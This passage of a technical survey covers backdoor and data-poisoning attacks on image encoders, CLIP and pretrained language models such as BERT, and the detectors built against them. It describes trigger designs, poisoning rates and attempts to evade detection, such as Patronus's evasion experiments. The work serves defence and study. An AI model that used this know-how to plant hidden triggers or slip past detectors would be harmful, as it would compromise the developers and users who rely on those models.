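An attacker who can only contribute images to contrastive training has no labels to falsify and cannot alter the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a square patch onto half the Rottweiler photographs in a 100-class dataset, or 0.5% of all its images. They suggest that the attack works because contrastive training pulls the embeddings of two versions of an image together. The patch looks much the same in both versions, so learning to detect it is an easy way to reduce the loss. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as a feature of Rottweilers.

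Saha and colleagues found that the attack failed when the patch was visible in only one version of the image. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the encoder links the patch to the dog when one version contains the patch and the other does not. The attack also failed against two older training methods that do not pull versions of an image together, although these produced much less accurate models.

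A backdoored encoder can still capture some of a patched image's content. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on a backdoored encoder built with BYOL, a method that pulls versions of the same image together but uses no negatives. The classifier mistook 966 patched images for Rottweilers, compared with 32 for a classifier on a clean encoder. But it classified 40.8% of patched images correctly, compared with 62.5% of clean ones.

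Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive backdoors under similar conditions, usually poisoning 1% of the training data with triggered images from the target class. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean samples, in some cases almost to zero within the first few passes through the data. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at similar rates.

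The embeddings also differed. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class and found their nearest neighbours in a pool with equal numbers of poisoned images and images from each class. In the supervised networks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from an unrelated class. They were far more common in the contrastive encoders, and for one encoder trained on CIFAR-100 they made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly as many as the target class itself. A supervised network can therefore give poisoned images the target label while keeping them in a separate cluster, whereas a contrastive backdoor mixes them with the target class.

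Li and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training has to learn from the poisoned samples. A supervised network can learn the trigger from the poisoned samples and the images' content from clean ones, but a contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned samples. The trigger links these samples to one another, and their content links them to clean images of the target class.

One test of the explanation varied the strength of the trigger. As the trigger grew stronger, the supervised attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, while the mutual information between the embeddings of the same image with and without the trigger fell to its minimum. The contrastive attacks did best at an intermediate strength. With SimCLR, the success rate was 9.8% for a patch of size 1, about the chance level for ten classes. It rose to 57.0% at size 5 but fell to 0.1% at size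 10. Two other contrastive methods did best at size 10 and had also failed by size 20. This fits the explanation, since a trigger that overwhelms the image's content also removes the link to the target class.

Triggered images clustered tightly even though their embeddings retained some of the images' original content. Li and colleagues found that, in a SimCLR encoder, the average distance between pairs of triggered images was smaller than in any clean class. On a normalised scale, it was 0, compared with at least 0.56 for the clean classes. The 0 presumably marks the smallest distance in the comparison and doesn't mean that the embeddings were identical.

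In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then trained a classifier on its embeddings of clean CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones, and it assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class. Li and colleagues suspect that the trigger had moved the images' embeddings into one cluster, though shifting them all by the same large offset could have caused similar errors. With a supervised encoder, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 14.3%. The supervised objective does not require collapse, but a classifier trained on that encoder's embeddings did about as badly on triggered images as the one trained on SimCLR's.

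### Fixed targets and content-dependent outputs

Most of these backdoors have one fixed target, but in others the output depends on the input's content, as with Gu and colleagues' trigger that turned each digit into the next one. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) covers both kinds in image generators. One kind of trigger produces a target concept, such as a dog. Another imposes a style, such as black-and-white, so the picture still depends on the user's description.

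Let X be the input's content, Y the output, and Z everything that one layer of the network passes on to the next. The network computes Y from Z, so Y cannot contain more information about X than Z does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information. If the output is always the same, the left side is zero, and Z need not contain any information about the content. If the trigger changes each of ten equally common digits to the next one, the input digit can be recovered from the output. Identifying that digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so Z must contain at least that much information about the content. A backdoor with one fixed target should therefore be able to discard the input's content, while one whose output depends on that content should have to retain the relevant part.

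A model with a fixed target can discard an input's content but does not have to, as the patch trigger in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows. *Information Blackhole* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models that reconstruct 3D shapes, where triggered shapes with a single target still formed subclusters by original category. Finding content in a fixed-target model is therefore consistent with the prediction, but finding that a model had lost content its output depends on would count against it.

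In a language model, such a test has to cover the hidden states of all tokens, because content missing from the last token's hidden state at one layer may return at a later layer through attention to earlier tokens. A high S would not refute the prediction either, because a shared offset could be the cause.

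## Finding poisoned training samples by clustering their embeddings

Developers can search for poisoned samples in a training set by looking for suspicious groups among the samples' embeddings. This depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate clusters in embedding space.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) gave the usual argument for clustering embeddings in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A network labels a real speed-limit sign by recognising the features of speed-limit signs. It gives a triggered stop sign the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. This difference should be visible in the embeddings even though the label is the same.

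Latent separability does not require collapse, since poisoned samples can be separate from clean ones and still vary a good deal among themselves. In Li and colleagues' comparison, poisoned images formed their own cluster in classifiers but mixed with the target class in contrastive encoders, which suggests that the separability assumption should hold better in classifiers.

### Activation clustering

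Chen and colleagues' method needs no trusted data. The developer trains a network on the suspect dataset, runs every training sample through it, and records the output of the last hidden layer. The developer then groups these embeddings by label, because the differences between classes would otherwise hide the smaller differences within each class.

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so the developer then reduces each group to ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen dimensions worked about as well as ten.

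The last step is two-means clustering. It starts with two centres, assigns every embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its embeddings, and repeats until nothing changes. Two-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contain two groups, because the number of clusters is an input. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, two-means cuts the line at 0.5 and puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75. The variance within the clusters is a quarter of the original variance, even though the line has no gap. Two-means therefore splits a clean class too, and the developer has to decide whether the split reflects two real groups.

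### Deciding whether a split matters

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of deciding which cluster, if any, is poisoned. The one that needs the least computation compares the clusters' sizes. If the attacker poisoned 15% of a class, the clusters should contain about 15% and 85% of its samples, whereas a clean class should split more evenly. The developer needs some idea of how much poison to expect and has to assume that it makes up less than half of the class.

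Another measure is the silhouette score, which shows how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster and b its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all samples. It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when a single cluster has been split arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

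The third, exclusionary reclassification, uses the samples' content. The developer removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on the rest, and has it classify the removed samples. Let l be the number it assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. A network trained without the trigger should classify triggered stop signs as stop signs, so l/p should be low for a poisoned cluster and high for a clean one. The default threshold is 1. For a poisoned cluster, the most common other class is the one the attacker took the images from.

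The results for four of the ten classes in the comparison show how the three checks differ:

| Class | Data | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | l/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | Poisoned | 15% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Digit 2 | Clean | 43% | 0.08 | 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | Poisoned | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4 | Clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs | Poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | Clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
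| Negative film reviews | Poisoned | 9% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative film reviews | Clean | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

Relative cluster size cannot distinguish the poisoned warning signs, which split 29 to 71, from the clean 4s, which split 30 to 70. The silhouette score of the warning signs was the same with and without poison. Only exclusionary reclassification separated every case. Over all ten classes, its l/p ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. It also takes the most computation, since each suspect cluster requires training another network.

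However, exclusionary reclassification would probably miss a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples' labels already fit their content. A new network would likely predict the same labels, so the method would classify the cluster as clean.

### What the clusters reflected

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, activation clustering identified the poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave an F1 of only 15.8%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Accuracy and F1 were both 100% on road signs, and on film reviews where the trigger was the string "travelerthehorse". The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class to make the clean samples more varied.

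However, the poisoned samples in most of these tests came from a single other class. Triggered 3s were labeled as 4s, and triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The clusters may therefore reflect what the images showed as much as the trigger. Chen and colleagues' own explanation supports this reading. They argue that a backdoored network still has to tell the two classes apart on clean inputs, so poisoned samples should stay close to the class they came from. In their plot of the merged digit class, triggered 4s, 5s and 6s lie near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, so the poisoned samples separate without collapsing together.

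### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in embedding space instead of a cluster. For each label, they subtract the mean embedding and find the direction v along which the embeddings vary most. A sample's score is the square of its distance from the mean along v. The developer sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many samples from every class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network.

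Poison creates extra variance because it shifts part of the class. Suppose a fraction ε of the samples with one label are poisoned. Let μ_D be the mean embedding of the clean samples, μ_W that of the poisoned ones, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W the shift between them. The mean of the whole class is

μ = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W

The clean mean is therefore εΔ away from μ, and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)Δ away in the opposite direction. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives

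(1 − ε)·ε²‖Δ‖² + ε·(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

The shift adds this much variance along Δ, on top of each group's variance around its own mean. It adds none in directions perpendicular to Δ.

Suppose the embeddings otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction. The shift doubles the variance along Δ if its length is 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 4.6 when 5% of the class is poisoned, 10 at 1%, and 32 at 0.1%. A much smaller increase could be indistinguishable from sampling noise. For example, 5,000 random vectors with 512 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction would have a sample variance of about 1.7 along their most variable direction by chance.

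Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, then a threshold along v separates the groups with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side. With σ = 1, this guarantee requires ‖Δ‖ to be at least about 11 when ε is 5% and 77 when ε is 0.1%. Even then, the number of clean samples on the wrong side could nearly equal the total number of poisoned samples, because the clean group is much larger.

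Rare poison is therefore hard to find with this method. As the poisoned fraction ε shrinks, the shift needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/√ε, but the shift the attacker needs stays the same, because a triggered input only has to cross the decision boundary. Grouping by label helps if all the poisoned samples have the same label. Ten poisoned samples among 100,000 are 0.01% of the dataset, but about 1% of their class if there are 100 classes of equal size. Without labels, the fraction stays at 0.01%.

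Tran and colleagues tested the method on poison that was not rare, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, again taken from one other class. They ran eight attacks at both levels, and in most cases the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, in an attack that had succeeded on only 74.2% of triggered images before the removal. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data.

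Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value of the class's embeddings, which measures spread along their most variable direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same method did not work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hid the shift.

The main doubt about these results is whether unusual but harmless samples would mislead the algorithm, since ordinary classes also contain subgroups. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested this. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code and reports attack success rates of 100% with only 1% of the data poisoned.

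### Changing the assumptions

Activation clustering examines each class separately, so its only evidence of how widely a class's clean samples normally scatter comes from samples that may include poison. SCAn, a later detector introduced in *Demon in the Variant*, also uses the other classes. It assumes that all classes scatter around their means in the same way, estimates a single covariance matrix for them, and tests whether each class fits this pattern better with one mean or two. This helps it avoid treating a widely scattered class as two groups just because an algorithm can split it, though a class with an unusual scatter of its own would violate the assumption. SCAn needs some clean data, but 1% of the training set was enough against an attack with up to eight triggers. *Demon in the Variant* tests it only on image classification.

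Unlike the spectral method, SPECTRE doesn't rely on poison being the largest source of variance in the class. Suppose the clean embeddings have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps because some photographs are much brighter than others, and 1 along all the rest. If 1% of the class is poisoned and the shift is 20, the poison adds 0.0099 × 400, or about 4. The variance along Δ rises fivefold, from 1 to about 5, but this is still far below the 100 along the first direction.

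SPECTRE therefore first whitens the embeddings, rescaling them so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the natural direction falls from 100 to 1, and the poisoned direction stands out at 5. But the developer does not know which samples are clean. A covariance estimate based on all of them would include the poison, and whitening would reduce the poisoned direction to 1 as well, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate that a small share of extreme samples cannot change much.

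*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that both parts are necessary. In its counterexample, all the poisoned samples collapse to a single point, yet ordinary spectral filtering still misses them. Without whitening, the filter projects the samples onto a natural direction in which the poison lies near the centre, so it discards clean samples and the share of poison can only rise. With ordinary whitening, no direction stands out, so the filter is no more likely to choose the poisoned direction than any other.

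SPECTRE has had mixed results in practice. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE found the poisoned samples in a set distilled from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but could not separate them from clean samples in a set distilled from CIFAR-10. SPECTRE has to estimate a covariance matrix, which is hard to do from a small synthetic dataset, so it may not fail in the same way on ordinary training sets.

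Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) drop the assumption that the samples form two clusters, with the poison in the smaller one. Their method uses density-based clustering, which joins samples that have enough close neighbours, so the number of clusters depends on the data. To judge a cluster, it adds the features of a representative sample to clean inputs from other classes and checks whether the network gives them the cluster's label. This tests directly for the behaviour of a trigger, so the poison doesn't have to be a minority.

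### The layer where separation appears

These methods usually examine a single layer near the end of the network. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that no single layer is right for every attack. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and plotted the embeddings at several depths. In an all-to-all attack, where a patch trigger moved each class to the next label, the poisoned images were separate from clean ones in shallow and middle layers but not in deep ones. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, the poisoned images were hard to distinguish in most layers.

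Such plots can distort distances, but the detection results support the claim. Hou and colleagues tested activation clustering on eight attacks with a single target label. It caught at least 90% of the poisoned images in six of them and none in the other two, one with a blended trigger and one clean-label attack. It caught less than 1% of the poisoned images in each of seven all-to-all attacks and seven untargeted attacks, which gave the poisoned images random labels.

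The clean-label failure is consistent with the doubt about Chen and colleagues' tests, since those poisoned images do show the target class. The failure with the blended trigger may be partly due to the experimental setup. The attacker poisoned 10% of the whole dataset and gave every poisoned image the same label, so poisoned images made up about half of that class, and looking for the smaller cluster was little better than guessing.

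The all-to-all result is harder to reconcile with the early results. Gu and colleagues' digit attack also moved each class to the next label, and activation clustering found almost all of the poisoned samples. CIFAR-10 photographs are much more varied than digits, and the networks differed too. One plausible explanation is that a network's last layer only has to preserve the label. If a triggered cat and a real dog must both be classified as dogs, a deep network can give them similar final embeddings even though its earlier layers still encode the patch.

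FLARE combines information from all of a network's hidden layers. Each layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where some feature occurs in the image. For each map, FLARE finds the least probable value given the map's usual mean and variance, and it joins these values into one vector per image. It then reduces the number of dimensions and clusters the whole dataset at once, without first grouping the images by label.

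The clustering algorithm raises a density threshold step by step, and clusters break up as their samples become too far apart to count as neighbours. FLARE measures a cluster's stability as the difference between the density at which it forms and the density at which it splits. Poisoned images share the trigger's features, so their cluster should hold together longer than the clean one. FLARE therefore labels the more stable of the two main clusters as poisoned. Deep layers split the clean images into their classes, which would make this comparison unreliable, so FLARE drops layers one at a time, starting with the last, until the larger cluster is stable. In one test, omitting this step raised the false positive rate from zero to 20.15%.

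Looking for a tight group of samples from many classes is much closer to looking for collapse than activation clustering is. FLARE caught at least 95% of the poisoned samples in 21 of the 22 CIFAR-10 attacks and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted attack with the warping trigger. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.3%.

Because FLARE always labels one cluster as poisoned, it also flags some images in a clean dataset. It flagged only 0.01% of the images in clean CIFAR-10, but 2.89%, or about 2,900 images, in clean Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. Hou and colleagues tested poisoning rates between 2% and 10%, and even 2% is very high for data from the web.

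### Rare poison in image–text data

CLIP learns from photographs and their captions, so its training data has no class labels to group samples by. Poisoning a very small share of that data can implant a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image–caption pairs from CC3M, a dataset collected from the web. They achieved a 100% attack success rate by adding a small patch to 0.01% of the images, about 230, and giving those images captions that named a banana.

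Their detectors look for isolated samples. The simplest score is the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. A refinement, the simplified local outlier factor, divides this distance by the same distance for each neighbour and takes the average:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ dₖ(q)/dₖ(o)

Here dₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the image q. A score well above 1 means q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. For example, if dₖ is 0.9 for q and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5.

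Huang and colleagues explain that looking for isolated samples can work even though poisoned images form a cluster, because they compute the scores in random batches of 2,048 images, with k set to 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains an average of 0.2 poisoned images, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are far away.

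With ResNet-50 as the image encoder, SLOF's AUROC was at least 97% against all ten attacks and 99.86% against the patch attack. But a threshold that caught 95% of the patched images also flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. It flagged about 5,700 clean images and 220 poisoned ones, so fewer than one in 25 flagged images was poisoned.

That hardly matters to a developer with millions of images. Using a closely related score, Huang and colleagues removed the most isolated 10% of the data and retrained the model. The patch's attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Much of what they removed may have been useless anyway, since the isolated images included notices that a picture was no longer available. Two other attacks still partly worked after retraining. One that used an image filter as its trigger succeeded on 9.6% of images, and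 one with several triggers and targets succeeded on 15%. Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, while two methods designed for classifiers took between 4 and 11 hours.

Sampling is only part of the explanation. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, a batch contained about 100 poisoned images, more than enough to supply all 16 nearest neighbours. The AUROC of the plain distance score was still 100%, and at 10% poisoning it was 95.4%. If the patch had given all these images almost the same embedding, their 16th neighbours would have been very close, and the detector would have ranked them as the least suspicious images in the batch. The poisoned images must therefore have been some distance from one another as well, though their embeddings could still have had a high average cosine similarity. The distances run into the tens, so Huang and colleagues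 cannot have scaled the embeddings to length 1, and long vectors can be far apart while pointing in almost the same direction.

SLOF's AUROC fell to 63% at the highest poisoning rate, 10%, because SLOF compares each image with neighbours that may be just as isolated. Raising the number of neighbours, k, to 256, more than the number of poisoned images in a typical batch, restored the AUROC to 99.99%.

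The results were weakest when the poisoned images matched their captions. When the attacker added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, SLOF's AUROC was 97.1% with ResNet-50 but 71.5% with ViT-B/16, another image encoder. Some loss would be expected from Li and colleagues' finding that contrastive training mixes such images with the target class. However, the attack on ViT-B/16 succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer who controls training can use ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train any other encoder on what remains.

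## Testing finished encoders and classifiers for a hidden trigger

Clustering requires the training data, which people who download a finished encoder or classifier rarely have. They can still search for an input change that acts as a trigger, test each incoming input separately, or disturb the network's internal values and see what it predicts.

Trigger inversion is a well-established method for testing classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a common detector of this kind, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest input change that makes the classifier give that label to every input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that label is probably an attacker's target.

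An encoder has no labels for Neural Cleanse to test, so Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on an encoder's embeddings and ran Neural Cleanse on those. They had backdoored the encoder so that triggered images got nearly the same embedding as a photograph of the digit 1 from SVHN. Neural Cleanse flagged the classifier for SVHN's house numbers, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. But classifiers for everyday objects and road signs, built on the same encoder, scored only 1.23 and 1.49. Neither task had a class for the attacker's target, so a defender would have had to guess which task to use.

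### Searching for a small patch

DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, needs no labels. It searches for a small patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding, whatever that embedding is.

The search adjusts a pattern t and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask sets how much of the original the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Stamping an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Every image gets the same mask and pattern. (Feng and colleagues write the formula the other way round, with the mask as the share of each pixel that survives. But they then minimise the mask, which under that convention would make the patch as large as possible. The version above fits their objective.)

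DECREE looks for the smallest total mask, summed over all pixels, for which

S > 0.99

S is the average pairwise cosine similarity of the stamped images. The threshold is close to 0.9904, the value Feng and colleagues measured with the real trigger on CIFAR-10.

Every encoder has some patch that meets this condition, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all images identical, so the test depends on the patch's size. In a clean encoder, the patch has to hide much of the picture to make the embeddings similar. A few pixels that resemble the trigger can be enough in a backdoored encoder, because training has already created a strong response to it. DECREE divides the total mask by its largest possible value to get the share of the picture that the patch replaces, and flags the encoder if that share is below 0.1.

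The search does not have to recover the real trigger. The recovered patches covered an average of only 3.7% of the image when the attacker's white square covered 9.8%, and 4.9% when it covered 19.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so DECREE can detect triggers larger than its threshold.

The gap between clean and backdoored encoders is sometimes narrow. In one pair of encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered patch covered 15.4% of the image for the clean encoder and 4.7% for the backdoored one. In another pair, trained on the much larger ImageNet, the figures were 11.1% and 5.3%, so the clean encoder only just passed.

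### What DECREE finds and misses

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. It flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones. Both false positives were among the 30 clean encoders that used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. All three misses were among 12 CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions containing the word "one". Triggered images cluster less tightly with such a target, so the search needed a larger patch. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three.

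The search took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder on CIFAR-10. It needs some clean images, but they do not have to come from the encoder's training data. The search also separated clean from backdoored encoders trained on CIFAR-10 when it used images from STL-10, another collection of everyday objects.

However, the test mostly covered strong backdoors with patch triggers. When the target was an image, Feng and colleagues included only backdoors that worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs. They also tried three other attacks. DECREE detected the one with a patch trigger and a high success rate, recovering a patch that covered about 8% of the picture. It missed CTRL, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and Saha and colleagues' attack. The recovered patch covered about 23% of the picture in both cases. Missing Saha and colleagues' attack is less worrying, because in this replication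 it succeeded on fewer than 10% of triggered images and there was little collapse to find.

DECREE assumes that one small patch can make nearly all embeddings point in the same direction. Adding the same large offset to every embedding also has this effect, so DECREE does not test whether the embeddings have lost information. It is much less likely to detect a trigger that works on only one class of images or that changes from image to image. An attacker who knows about the test can also train the backdoor to evade it, although this makes the attack less reliable.

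### Searching for output vectors instead of words

DECREE can change a pixel slightly, check whether the similarity rises, and continue in the same direction if it does. A search for a text trigger cannot do this directly, because a word such as "cf" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by searching for the trigger's effect on the model's output. The paper studies pre-trained language models such as BERT, which turn text into vectors on which users build their own classifiers. An attacker who publishes such a model does not know what labels those classifiers will have, so the attacker trains the model to output a fixed vector for each trigger while keeping its output for clean text normal. Any classifier built on the model will assign some label to this vector, and adding the trigger to almost any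 text will then produce that label.

The attacker cannot control which label a trigger produces, so it helps to plant several triggers with very different vectors. Wei and colleagues used six triggers, including "cf" and "mn", and filled each trigger's vector with blocks of 1s and −1s. Using several triggers gives a backdoored model several target regions instead of one.

Two observations about these models guided the search. Wei and colleagues inserted trigger words and 200 random words, one at a time, into the same sentence. The random words hardly changed the output of a backdoored BERT model, but the triggers moved it far away. When they inserted a trigger into 200 different film-review sentences, the widely scattered outputs gathered at one point in a two-dimensional plot.

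LMSanitator searches for both effects, separation and collapse, at once. It inserts seven artificial word embeddings at a random position in each text. These lists of numbers need not correspond to any real word, so the search can adjust them gradually, as DECREE adjusts pixels. The loss has a separation part, which falls as the output moves away from what the model produces for the unaltered text, and a collapse part, which falls as the outputs for different texts become more alike.

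LMSanitator discards results in which the output moves far from normal but different texts still produce different outputs, because artificial embeddings can have this effect on a clean model too. It also discards inserted embeddings with values outside the range found in real words, since an extreme input may disturb any model. It flags the model if at least one output vector remains after 30 rounds.

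The search needs multiple rounds because it often fails. With one vector planted in RoBERTa-large, it succeeded only about once in 20 attempts. Each round therefore starts from different words, and an extra loss term discourages the search from returning to vectors it has already found.

LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them clean. It flagged 29 of the 480 clean models and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Of the 40 it missed, 27 were RoBERTa-large models and none were the smaller RoBERTa-base models. The defender also needs suitable settings for each type of model. Wei and colleagues chose them by building five backdoored models of each type, so the results depend partly on having examples of an attack to tune the settings with.

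Finding every vector takes longer than finding one. In a separate test on 42 backdoored models with six vectors each, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 after 1,000 searches per model. It also found vectors that nobody had planted. At least one of these was a combination of planted vectors, because inserting both "qt" and "pt" into a text produced almost the same output. Wei and colleagues then found 11 of the 12 planted vectors in two backdoored models that other researchers had published.

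LMSanitator can also use the recovered vectors to detect triggered inputs to a running model. It compares the signs of the model's output with those of each vector and treats the input as triggered if at least 80% agree. Random signs would agree about half the time. In most of Wei and colleagues' tests, clean texts matched less than 70% of the signs and triggered texts matched more than 90%. The attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 of 72 combinations of attack, model and task.

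### Searching for several triggers at once

The monitoring works best when the language model stays fixed and the user trains only a small addition. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Patronus* that ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its output vectors, so a vector recovered from the downloaded model may no longer match. The trigger words stay the same, so their detector, Patronus, searches for those instead. This objection applies more to monitoring than to detection, because a defender can test the model before fine-tuning it.

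Zhao and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between texts with and without a trigger. Adding the trigger raised it from 0.638 to 0.652 in a clean BERT model and from 0.688 to 0.991 in a backdoored one, which is 97% of the possible rise. The trigger also moved the texts' embeddings much farther in the backdoored model, where the similarity between clean and triggered texts was 0.084, compared with 0.971 in the clean model.

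Patronus starts with eight random words as candidate triggers and adds them to copies of clean texts. It then applies a contrastive loss in which texts with the same candidate form positive pairs, and texts with other candidates, or with none, are negatives. The loss is low when the embeddings of texts that share a candidate are close together and far from those of all other texts.

A search for several triggers at once relies on each trigger the attacker planted collapsing its texts to a different place in embedding space. Mixing texts with different triggers would lower the average similarity, so the search compares only texts that contain the same candidate trigger. The distance between the resulting clusters is further evidence of a backdoor.

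To improve a candidate, Patronus estimates what would happen to the loss if another word took its place:

change in loss ≈ (e_w − e_t)·∇L

Here e_t is the embedding of the current candidate, e_w is the embedding of the new word, and ∇L measures how the loss responds to small changes in e_t. This approximation lets Patronus score the whole vocabulary without running the model separately for each word. Patronus keeps several of the best combinations, updates them one word at a time, and repeats. For multi-token triggers, it chooses from a list of 7,000 complete words, because changing each token separately would often produce meaningless strings.

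Patronus then counts a candidate as a trigger if it meets two conditions: the similarity between a text with the candidate and the same text without it is below 0.4, and the similarity between different texts that contain the candidate is above 0.9. This check was 98.7% accurate on a mixed set of real triggers and ordinary words. With the same thresholds, it was 95.3% accurate on GPT-Neo, a generative model.

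The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. It flagged none of the 15 clean models, but 15 is too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared how many triggers each method recovered. On one group of models with single-token triggers, Patronus found all of them in 31 hours, while LMSanitator found 92% in 104 hours. Both methods found a smaller share of triggers made of several tokens, with Patronus finding 77% to 86% and LMSanitator 61% to 76%, depending on the attack.

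The attacker had planted only about half of the words that Patronus flagged in backdoored models. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the others to training several triggers together, which fits Wei and colleagues' discovery of combined vectors. These other words are still evidence of a backdoor, but a defender should not assume that the attacker planted every word on the list.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to evade the search by changing the attacker's training. One version kept triggered outputs close to clean ones, and another pushed apart the outputs for texts with the same trigger. Both largely stopped the attack from working. A third drew the outputs for different triggers together, which left one of the two attacks effective, but Patronus still found most of its triggers. Collapse therefore seems hard to remove without losing the backdoor when an attack relies on fixed output vectors.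 The result does not extend to attacks that don't use fixed vectors.

### Masking one image step by step

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, test a single image by making many versions of it, each with a little more hidden.

They argue that the trigger almost entirely determines a triggered image's embedding, an effect they call attention hijacking. Hiding part of the background should then barely change the embedding. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working, the rest of the image regains its influence, and the embedding changes abruptly. An ordinary image has no single dominant feature, so its embedding should change more smoothly as more of it is masked.

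This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that a text trigger takes over most of the attention in a prompt. The evidence here is mainly example attention maps and embedding plots. One of the networks, ResNet-18, has no attention layers like those in a text encoder, so "attention" there can only mean the parts of the image that influence the embedding.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order. It ignores the last quarter of the sequence, where even a clean image has lost too much information for its embedding to stay stable. It then calculates the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) among the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a fixed factor to set the radius for density-based clustering. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, BackdoorIDS flags the image.

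Both effects make a triggered image easier to detect. Suppose the factor is 5. A clean image whose first embeddings are 0.02 apart gets a radius of 0.1, wide enough to link a sequence of moderate changes. A triggered image whose first embeddings are 0.0002 apart gets a radius of 0.001, so the later jump easily splits the sequence in two.

The following results compare BackdoorIDS with DeDe, the detector that reconstructs images with a decoder. BadEncoder, DRUPE and BadCLIP use patch triggers, while BadVision blends its trigger into the whole image.

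| Attack and model | BackdoorIDS: triggered images caught | BackdoorIDS: clean images flagged | DeDe: triggered images caught | DeDe: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 25.3% |
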